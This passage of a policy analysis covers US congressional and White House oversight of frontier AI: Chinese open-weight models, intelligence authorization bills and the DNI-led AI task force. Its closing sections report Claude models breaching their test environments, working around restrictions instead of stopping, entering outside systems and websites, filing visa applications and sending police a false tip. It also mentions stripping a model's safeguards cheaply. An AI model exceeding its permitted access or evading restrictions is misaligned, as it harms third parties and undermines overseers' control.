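Committees can also investigate on their own. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Over seven months, their staff collected documents and received briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The Homeland Security Committee also lists classified briefings, consultations with frontier AI developers, closed meetings with federal agencies, and a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

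The committees reached five findings. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives much of the evidence behind them:

1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. The public learned that Anysphere had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI only after an independent developer recognized it.
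2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the top American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. The September advisory assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns, probably with their government's awareness.
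4. Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, supports the developers with state money, and has begun to profit from this.
5. The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may not reveal them. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The committees had good evidence on the three American companies, because they could demand records and question staff. The committees called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases can't show how common Chinese models are across the economy. The download figures help estimate this, but one company may download a model a hundred times and never use it.

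The third finding matters most for forecasting. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models' answers, American companies could slow them by blocking suspicious accounts. But evidence that distillation happened does not show how much of their progress it explains. To judge that, the committees would need to know how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, and the only evidence might be a laboratory's internal experiments.

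The chairmen made 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026) summarized in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They want the government to support American open-weight models and test Chinese ones systematically. They also want a standard for tracing a model's origin and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Hours after Trump returned from meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, they urged him to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

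The report has two public annexes, on Zhipu's military connections and on state support for Chinese developers, and a third that is classified. The table of contents doesn't give the classified annex's subject. That annex may contain stronger evidence on Zhipu, or evidence on something else. Members of Congress who disagree with it cannot discuss it openly, just as Durbin could not in 2002.

### How far behind is China?

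Garbarino and Moolenaar wrote that it was no longer safe to assume China was six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their public evidence supports this only weakly. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so the gap was only slightly shorter than six months.

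They have a better argument about access. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, while anyone can download Zhipu's model. According to the committees, removing most of that model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the share of requests it refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A criminal group could therefore get similar abilities from the Chinese model sooner than from the American one, even though the American one came first.

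Other estimates of the gap vary:

- In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on the CCP that China's frontier AI was generally thought to be about seven months behind.
- In October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- On December 3 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

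To turn scores into months, an analyst finds when the best American model first reached the Chinese model's current score. If a Chinese model scores 160 in December and the best American model first reached 160 in September, the gap is three months. The result depends on which tests the analyst picks. Raschka measured general ability and Epoch AI measured hacking, so they can both be right, and their figures do not show that China halved the gap between October and December.

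Such comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. 机器之心 reported that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The gap between the two countries' best existing models may therefore be longer than three months. But Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, and if one of those is much better than their released ones, the gap could be shorter.

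Secret sources could help most with this question. They could reveal how good a laboratory's unreleased model is, whether the Chinese military gets it before the public, and whether Beijing plans to stop open releases. They could also show how much a laboratory relies on distillation, and so whether its progress would continue without access to American models. They would add much less about a model anyone can download, because public testers can measure its abilities directly.

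Even with perfect intelligence on China, the agencies could not measure the gap between American and Chinese AI without also knowing about unreleased American models. The law limits how they can collect on American companies, so they would have to rely on voluntary disclosures or on testers such as CAISI. The House Intelligence Committee's version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) had a section on "net assessments" of China, a term that normally means comparing the strengths of both sides. The final act does not include that section.

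The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. A model that can disable a hospital's computers is dangerous even if an American model could do the same a year earlier. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Unlike the 48 hours for the Iranian notice, this period would start with a public event rather than an official's finding. Three days is short for a thorough test, however, and the deadline would not cover models that China keeps secret.

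## The intelligence authorization bills for 2027

Congress can create the reporting duties that presidents left out of their AI orders, and it usually does so in the yearly intelligence authorization act. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) has a title on AI with eleven sections. Most concern the agencies' own use of AI, and none requires the agencies to report, regularly or urgently, on what the best AI systems can do.

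The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill on May 20, 2026, by 14 votes to 3, with Democrats Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff opposed. It published its report on August 5. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and Democratic vice chairman, Mark Warner, wrote the base text together.

### Rules for the agencies' own AI

Section 702 would require the DNI to start by examining intelligence agencies' use of AI in work that can lead to a military strike. The DNI would have 60 days to review the rules for this use and 90 days to review every process in which AI helps inform lethal targeting. The National Intelligence Council would study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors, and how to catch them. After 180 days, the congressional intelligence committees would get a report on which tools the agencies use, how much the tools do on their own, and whether a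 person must check the output. Section 706 would also require the agencies to label such output with the name of the model that produced it.

Section 703 deals mainly with AI agents, systems that choose actions and carry them out on a computer network. The DNI would have a year to check whether the agencies' access controls work for agents as well as for people. Until then, no other department could use the agencies' information in its own agents. The intelligence community's chief AI officer would have 180 days to set up a process for tracking incidents in which someone compromises an agency's AI system. The section does not require anyone to report those incidents to Congress.

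Section 705 would require the bill's only recurring AI report. Within 90 days of passage, and every 180 days after that until October 2032, the DNI would tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI that an agency is considering for the coming year. A use counts as novel if it is missing from the agency's inventory, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or meets the government's definition of "high-impact". For each use, the DNI would describe the risks, the tests done so far, the tests still needed, and whether the agencies can pay for them. The reports would be classified. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the committees would receive about a dozen reports.

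Congress could have used a similar format for reports on foreign AI. The DNI could report every 180 days on each important foreign system, the evidence for what it can do, and the tests American agencies still need to run. But the DNI can compile a section 705 report by asking agencies about their own plans, while a report on foreign laboratories would depend on intelligence collection that might fail.

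Two other sections concern the agencies' own systems. Section 707 would pay for research into how the agencies' use of AI could accidentally start or worsen a conflict. Section 711 would ban models with a record of generating sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, unless the developer or the agencies fix the problem.

### Duties about AI that others build

Four sections would give the DNI or the NSA work on AI from outside the agencies:

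| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 701 | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence on foreign threats with AI developers | Start within 180 days of passage | Developers; the intelligence committees get one report, at least 90 days before the pilot ends |
| 704 | NSA, through the same center | Give researchers a subsidized place to study AI security, including on unreleased models if the developers consent | None | Researchers, other agencies and developers |
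| 709 | DNI, through the National Intelligence Council | Analyze the risks of an AI export license, or of an AI agreement with a foreign government | At least 90 days before the license or agreement | The President and the intelligence committees |
| 710 | NSA director | Report on how the government handles security flaws in AI systems, and brief on the flaws that AI finds in other software | 90 days after passage | The intelligence committees |

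Under section 701, the NSA could warn a developer that a foreign government was trying to break into its network, sabotage its training data or copy its models through distillation. Developers could send information back, and the government would have to keep it out of public records. The NSA could not use the program to set standards for AI, and the section gives the agency no new power to collect intelligence on Americans.

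The definition of who may take part has two problems. First, a "covered person" must be "a United States citizen", which normally means an individual. The drafters clearly had companies in mind, since the section refers to a covered person's employees and the committee's report describes the program as one for frontier AI developers. Second, a covered person must supply its AI or infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A developer that sells nothing to either would be ineligible, even if it had very good models that foreign spies might want to steal.

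Congress would hear little about the pilot while it ran. If the bill passed at the end of 2026, the NSA would have to start by about the end of June 2027, and its report could arrive as late as the end of March 2030. The report would assess the program, including how many companies took part and how well the NSA had protected its sources, but would not have to cover what the NSA had learned about anyone's models.

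The Senate Intelligence Committee gave the job of collecting developers' voluntary reports of intrusions to the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of the DNI's office that coordinates work against foreign spies. Both must also brief the companies. The committee had heard repeatedly that officials were not engaging enough with leading AI companies on foreign espionage, and it thought faster security clearances would help. It did not set a deadline.

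Section 704 would give outside researchers closer access to unreleased models, but only if the developers agree. It would also require the NSA to use, where practicable, computing resources provided under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked 16 months before the committee approved the bill. The drafters may have copied the passage from an older proposal. Some of those resources may still exist, but the NSA could hardly base its plans for a test center on them.

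### A risk analysis before each export license

Section 709 is the most demanding of the four. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, the machines that make them and the weights of some American models. The Senate Intelligence Committee said it knew of no formal mechanism for giving the President and Congress a full national security assessment before an important AI export. It pointed out that Congress already requires intelligence assessments for comparable exports. It did not name any, but nuclear technology is a likely example.

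The DNI would have to cover ten subjects, including the buyer country's export controls, its commercial ties to China and Russia, and any suspected transfers of AI technology to them. The DNI would also assess what would happen if the technology were passed on, especially "relative to the progress" of those two countries. This is the closest the U.S. Senate comes to asking how good Chinese AI is in the bill. To answer, the DNI would need to assess China's best models and how much the exported chips would improve them. The report must be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, but the section does not require anyone to publish it.

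An American decision on an export license would trigger the analysis, so its timing would depend on when exporters apply. The DNI would have to write an analysis of the Netherlands if an American company wanted to sell chip-making equipment there, but section 709 would not require one about a large advance by a Chinese laboratory if nobody applied for a license that month.

The workload could also be a problem. The section covers all semiconductor manufacturing equipment, makes no exception for close allies or small orders, and applies to transfers within a country as well as exports. If Commerce approved 400 such licenses a year, the National Intelligence Council would have to finish more than one analysis every day, while an ordinary National Intelligence Estimate takes it months. It would probably write one analysis per country and attach it to every license for that country with small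 changes. Members might then stop reading them. A minimum value or a list of countries would make the duty easier to carry out.

The 90 days would also be a waiting period, because Commerce could not grant a license sooner. The committees could use that time to object, but they could not block the license. The evidence would be at least three months old by the time Commerce acted, and the section does not require the DNI to update it.

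### Flaws in AI, and flaws that AI finds

When the NSA discovers a flaw in widely used software, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor, who can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Section 710 would require the NSA director to evaluate whether this process can handle flaws in AI systems, such as a way to steal a model or switch off its safeguards. If it cannot, and the flaws deserve this kind of review, the director would have 30 days to set up a procedure for them.

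The director would also have to brief the committees on how many flaws AI is finding in ordinary software, and on whether attackers now find and use them so quickly that the government should disclose more. This briefing would come closer to measuring an AI capability than most of the bill does. If the NSA told the committees that AI had found ten times as many flaws as a year before, members would learn something important about the models, whoever built them. But it is a single briefing, and the number of flaws found depends on how much people spend running the models as well as on the models' ability.

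Section 708 is meant to find weak points in American systems, but it would have a similar side benefit, because researchers would learn what some current models can do in an attack. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the agencies, would run frontier models in isolated test environments to see how hostile AI might attack the agencies' systems. The section lists "the accelerated development of artificial intelligence capabilities by foreign nations" as one source of weaknesses in those systems. The researchers could take up to 90 days to start and would have to brief the committees within 180 days of passage, so a late start would leave them only three months for the work.

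### What the bill leaves out

Neither the bill's text nor the committee's report contains a general requirement to track the capability of frontier AI or to notify Congress urgently of an advance. None of the senators who attached their own views to the report asked for one. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, welcomed the measures to keep AI technology from spreading to adversaries. He also defended Congress's constitutional authority to order intelligence assessments, but the missing assessments he wanted were about Israeli settlements and settler violence in the West Bank.

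The committee did write this sort of duty for other subjects. Section 611 would have the DNI and the Pentagon's intelligence chief set up a China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force within 60 days, to look for signs that China was about to attack Taiwan. Its members would be nine named officials, including the heads of the CIA and the NSA, who would meet at least every three months. They would agree on a set of indicators, decide what the agencies must collect to watch them, and develop shared methods of analysis. The task force would employ up to 25 people and last five years.

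A similar task force for AI could watch for several of the signs that analysts of China already look for, such as a sudden rise in chip smuggling. Agreeing on these signs in advance would help, because each is weak alone and different agencies would notice different ones. The AI task force would probably give more false warnings than one watching for an invasion, because an AI breakthrough is much harder to recognize and an invasion requires preparations that satellites can see.

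The Taiwan task force would not have to warn Congress urgently either. Its one required report, due after 180 days, would cover its staff, spending, indicators and recommendations. If it saw an invasion coming, the committees would still depend on the general duty to keep them informed.

The committee also wants the agencies to pay more attention to foreign scam centers and to China's activities in space between the Earth and the Moon. Section 607 would state Congress's view that the DNI should treat foreign cybercriminals as a national intelligence priority, and would require a public report on them. On space, the committee asked for an assessment of how well the agencies can collect intelligence on China's plans and how much money they would need over five years. Had it asked for a similar assessment of Chinese AI laboratories, members would have learned whether the agencies can see much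 inside them.

The bill contains several duties of prompt notice, but all of these concern things that American officials do:

- Agencies must notify the intelligence committees immediately when they use certain powers to declassify information (section 307).
- They must give notice on the same day if they refer a current or former intelligence employee to the Justice Department for a possible crime (section 608).
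- The President has 15 days to report a significant change in intelligence sharing with Israel (section 622).

Unlike such events, an AI advance usually has no clear date. The committee may have thought a trigger based on an AI advance would be too hard to draft, or it may not have considered one.

In its report, the Senate Intelligence Committee thanked the agencies for keeping it "fully and currently informed of the nuclear developments of Russia and China", which suggests that members expect to hear about foreign advances anyway. Section 502 of the National Security Act also uses the phrase "fully and currently informed", but mentions only the agencies' own activities. If the agencies and the committee both treat the phrase as covering foreign nuclear weapons, it could equally cover foreign AI. This is some evidence against the narrow reading of section 502, though a committee's thanks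 cannot change the law or create a deadline.

The committee then made some of the intelligence public, writing that China had carried out yearly tests related to nuclear weapons at its Lop Nur site, some intended to produce explosions equal to hundreds of tons of TNT. It published nothing as specific about Chinese AI, though it did say that foreign adversaries had used or illegally acquired American AI for propaganda, hacking and weapons design.

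The classified annex may contain more, such as an order for an assessment of foreign AI. Any senator may read it under the committee's rules. Wyden and Heinrich voted against the bill partly because of intelligence activities that the annex supports, but they could not say what those were. Wyden had filed two amendments to the annex five days before the committee met. Cotton ruled that the amendments had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling 9 to 8. Wyden, who had served on the committee for more than 25 years, could not recall it ever before refusing to consider an amendment to the annex.

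### American developers and the definition of intelligence

Section 308 of the bill would further limit the DNI's power over American AI companies. It would give the DNI "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The CIA has worked under nearly the same restriction since 1947. The DNI doesn't issue subpoenas now, so in practice the section would mostly stop a future President from giving the DNI such powers. The vaguest phrase is "internal security functions", which a company could argue includes inspecting its models for dangers to the public. That argument matters more now that the DNI chairs the White House's AI task force.

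Section 609 would change the National Security Act's definition of "intelligence". The term now "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which leaves room to argue that other information also counts. Section 609 would replace "includes" with "means". It would also limit "national intelligence", which the DNI must deliver to the President and Congress, to information about foreign threats. The current definition covers any matter bearing on national or homeland security.

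Cotton and four other Republicans said they wanted to stop what they called "mission creep into purely domestic activities" under Biden. Their main example was the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, which had analyzed domestic terrorism with no foreign connection. Section 506 would bar that office from targeting any American citizen or company for collection, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. The office could still exchange information with companies.

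Suppose an American developer trains a model that can break into well-defended networks and keeps it for internal research. Under the new definitions, the agencies could track a Chinese attempt to steal the model, because that is counterintelligence, or a foreign government that bought access to it. But if the only concern was that the company could not control its own model, there would be no foreign threat to track. Under current law, the DNI could at least argue that such a model bears on national security and that Congress should hear about it, but Section 609 would remove most of the basis for that argument.

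Limits on domestic spying already make it hard for the agencies to collect on an American company, so the practical effect would be modest. There is also a good case for the limits, because agencies that work in secret can easily misuse their powers against citizens. That concern is bipartisan. Wyden, a Democrat who voted against the bill, warned that the National Counterterrorism Center was moving into domestic law enforcement. For AI, it would be safer if a civilian body such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined American models and sent its findings to Congress. But the bill does not give that job to anyone else, and companies submit models to CAISI voluntarily.

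Other parts of the bill would improve the connections between intelligence officials and people who know American AI:

- Section 606 would place a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department by 2028. Its director would make sure that threat information reaches the department, and would let Commerce experts without clearances share what they know. Wyden called the office a "wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion" of the intelligence community.
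- Section 605 would send ten employees a year, two from each of five agencies, to work at technology organizations outside government. They could spend the year at an AI developer if it agreed to take them.
- Section 609 would also make clear that the DNI can share intelligence with other federal agencies, which would include Commerce.

Section 501 would let the NSA director send national security intelligence to "legislative" as well as executive recipients. The director could therefore report a major foreign advance in AI directly to the intelligence committees. The section permits such reports but does not require them, and the director would decide what was appropriate to send.

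### Late reports, and reports nobody needs

A new AI report would not help much if it arrived late or was overlooked among the others. Section 616 of the U.S. Senate bill would repeal or cut back 18 older requirements for reports, briefings and the like that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. They cover subjects such as foreign influence at universities, software licenses, and the economic effects of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. None specifically concerns AI, though one, on cooperation between the agencies and the Commerce Department against foreign commercial threats, could have included threats to AI companies. The AI title alone would create at least eight new reports and briefings.

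Public evidence on how promptly the agencies report is patchy, because nobody publishes a list of due dates and deliveries. The available evidence suggests that lateness is common. The Iran reports came late, and the agencies ignored an order to set up a working group on Ukraine. In its August report, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that it had "historically not received timely notice" when agencies declassified information about sources and methods, so it wrote a duty of immediate notice into section 307. Cotton and his colleagues also objected that Avril Haines, the DNI under Biden, had not told Congress about changes in intelligence support to Israel, although the Secretary of Defense had reported pauses in weapons shipments. They noted that Congress had never put the DNI under the same notification rules as the Secretary. This is a fair argument for writing specific duties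 instead of relying on goodwill.

Agencies can also miss a legal standard for years without much consequence. They have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has received a clean audit, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Reports that arrive on time can still contain bad data. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found serious problems in the security clearance data that ODNI collects. ODNI did not properly check what the agencies sent. A table of foreign models and their test scores could also be unreliable if each agency tested in its own way.

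Finding out whether members read what they receive is even harder. The aides' count for the 2002 Iraq estimate is unusual, and no comparable figure is public for recent reports. Repealing 18 requirements might help a little by giving staff fewer papers to check. A short AI report with the main changes on its first page would probably help more.

### How old is a six-monthly report?

Even if every report arrives on time, the committees may be relying on evidence that is several months old. Suppose the DNI had to report on frontier AI every 180 days, and the agencies needed 60 days to write, coordinate and approve each report. If they stopped collecting evidence on January 1, the committees would receive the report on March 2, when its evidence was at least 60 days old. By the time the next report arrived on August 29, that evidence would be at least 240 days old.

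When a member opens the latest report on a random day, its information is on average 150 days old, which is the 60-day drafting time plus half of the 180-day cycle. The information can be up to 240 days old, which is the drafting time plus the whole cycle.

To see what that means for AI, one can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI merges the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In 150 days it would rise by 14 × 150/365, or about 6 points, and in 240 days by about 9. The table shows how other schedules would compare:

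| Reporting cycle | Drafting time | Average age | Greatest age | Points behind, average | Points behind, greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 60 days | 243 days | 425 days | 9 | 16 |
| 180 days | 60 days | 150 days | 240 days | 6 | 9 |
| 180 days | 30 days | 120 days | 210 days | 5 | 8 |
| 90 days | 60 days | 105 days | 150 days | 4 | 6 |

Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best public American ones by three months, which is shorter than the average age of 150 days. By the time a typical member read the report, Chinese models could have reached the level it reported for the American leaders. If the agencies delivered the next report 90 days late, as they easily might, the greatest age would rise to 330 days and the gap to about 13 points.

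Cutting the drafting time by 30 days lowers the average age as much as shortening the cycle by 60 days, and requires no extra reports. The agencies could save this time by keeping a running draft, or by letting each agency add its dissent instead of negotiating a common text. But the shorter cycle lowers the maximum age more.

AI progress comes in jumps when developers finish new models, not at the steady rate these figures assume. A report might go four months without missing anything important, then miss the one system that matters. More frequent reports can only partly solve this, so legislators still need urgent notifications alongside recurring reports.

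### The House bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (H.R. 9624) is dated July 9, 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved it in a closed meeting on July 20. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race".

Most of that focus is on getting more AI into the agencies. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, the bill would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions. It would also write the NSA's AI Security Center into permanent law, expand its role and strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety. Federal News Network reported that the unclassified text gives no amounts for the new funding.

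The House bill would also establish in law the post of chief AI officer of the intelligence community. Haines had appointed one, but it is unclear whether anyone holds the job now. Section 703 of the Senate bill assigns several tasks to this officer, so the two bills complement each other on this point. If the post is empty, the Senate bill's deadlines might pass with nobody responsible for meeting them.

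Some of the House provisions that would help most with tracking foreign AI do not state that purpose. The bill would make the DNI tell Congress how much money and how many people each program devotes to open sources, which supply much of the evidence on foreign laboratories. Members could then see whether the agencies take open-source work seriously. The bill would also require an evaluation of how AI could help with that work. CyberScoop described a further pilot program to share intelligence on cyber threats with state and local governments, which run many of the water systems and hospitals that an AI-assisted attack could hit.

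Another provision, in the House bill, would cut off intelligence funding to the national laboratories unless they refuse entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. These laboratories belong to the Energy Department, which Biden had asked to test AI models for nuclear risks. The rule would reduce the danger of espionage, but it could make the work harder by keeping out foreign-born AI researchers whom the laboratories need.

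The two committees also differ on law enforcement powers. The Senate committee would deny them to the DNI, while the House committee would give them to the inspector general inside the DNI's office. The proposals are compatible because the inspector general investigates the agencies, not the public. Christopher Fox, the inspector general, supports the House proposal and argues that it would have helped protect whistleblowers and preserve evidence in past scandals. The powers could strengthen an investigation into whether officials had suppressed a warning about AI, but they would not give Fox authority over AI companies.

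The House committee's summary, like the Senate bill, lists no recurring assessment of frontier AI and no urgent notice of a foreign advance.

### The compromise text

Congress is trying to pass both intelligence bills as part of the yearly defense bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released a final text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. The intelligence authorization act is Division F of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

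Negotiators can change or drop anything a committee has approved. In the previous year, they left out the House's reforms of open-source intelligence and its section on net assessments of China. They could also change or drop the Senate's AI sections. Section 709 seems the most at risk because it would delay export licenses that companies and the Commerce Department want quickly.

Neither chamber had passed the defense bill when its text was released. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee would take up the 4,110-page text the next day. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded after December 11. Congress has passed a defense bill every year since 1961, so it will probably pass this one too, but any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

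The majority also changes in January, and new committee chairs will decide which reports to press for. They could revive proposals that failed on party lines in the Senate committee, such as Wyden's amendment on whistleblower protections, which lost 8 to 9. They could also add an AI notice to the 2028 bill, though that might not become law until the end of 2027. If the compromise keeps section 705 and the President signs it in December, the first report on the agencies' own new uses of AI will be due around the end of March.

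## The AI task force led by the Director of National Intelligence

In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted for a 2027 bill that would confine the DNI more closely to foreign threats (sections 308 and 609). Less than five months later, Trump put the DNI in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that deals mostly with American companies. The task force oversees a set of voluntary safety promises, is designing a system for companies to report incidents, and will advise Trump on regulation. Little of this is intelligence work in the usual sense, so it is unclear which members of Congress have a right to hear about it.

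### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that same day.

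Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
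3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. The information goes to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. If a company found that its new model could break into well-defended networks, it could comply with the accord by telling only its board.

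The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The promise about hacking was a response to earlier incidents. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and then got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

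### How Clayton got the job

Earlier in September, Trump had said the government would watch the industry closely "through the Department of Justice". On the morning of the signing, *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether an AI czar or a task force was a White House priority. Five days later, on October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, his DNI, to lead the new task force.

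Clayton leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Other members include the Vice President, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

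Clayton's experience as a financial regulator is more relevant to the accord than his current office is. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects Clayton to let the six companies set up a similar body for AI. He predicts that the task force would give that body voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needs more power over the body.

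Unless Congress provided them, an AI body would lack two legal supports that the brokers' body has. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. Nguyen points out that the authority also has thousands of members and some directors who represent the public, which makes it harder for a few firms to control. He suggests that the AI body admit government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use the models. If the companies ignored their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to an overseer chosen by the task force.

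Clayton also has to manage a divided administration. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes two camps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary review of new models, while Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Officials expect Clayton to bring the camps together, much as a DNI does with 18 intelligence agencies.

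### The charter and its 120 days

The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. What is publicly known about the charter comes largely from a White House summary of the meeting, which set up the force for 120 days. That period should end on February 12, 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) and other reports describe this division of work:

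| Work | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the September accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
| Reporting and response, including the system for incident reports | Michael |
| Critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks | Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson |
| A study of AI risks | Sacks |

Sacks's study is probably the report that the task force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force will pass questions about jobs and the economy to the Labor Department.

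No statute gives the force any authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The force itself cannot fine a company or demand its documents, but its members still have the powers of their own offices, and Trump can tell them how to use most of those powers. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing.

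By the end of the 120 days, the task force must write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the task force also aims to prevent "overregulation". Kupor told Axios that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete, and that one possible outcome is dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. The recommendations will go to the President, but the published descriptions include no promise of a copy for Congress or the public.

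The public may learn more from the science advisers than from the task force. Federal law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to hold open meetings, but it exempts groups made up only of federal officials, and the task force appears to be one.

The DNI does have to send Congress his yearly assessment of worldwide threats at about the same time, on February 1, 2027. Clayton could use it to tell the intelligence and armed services committees what he has learned about foreign AI, but he wouldn't have to include accidents at American companies.

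### Anthropic's October disclosures

The task force received its first case before it had a charter. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

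A State Department spokesman said one test model had submitted visa applications. This prompted what the task force called its first "action", according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In another case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did not mislead any detectives. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting the tip and reporting it to them "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

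The White House responded to the disclosures by demanding that companies report such incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The force's four leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", poor corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning but mentions no deadline after which a notification would count as delayed.

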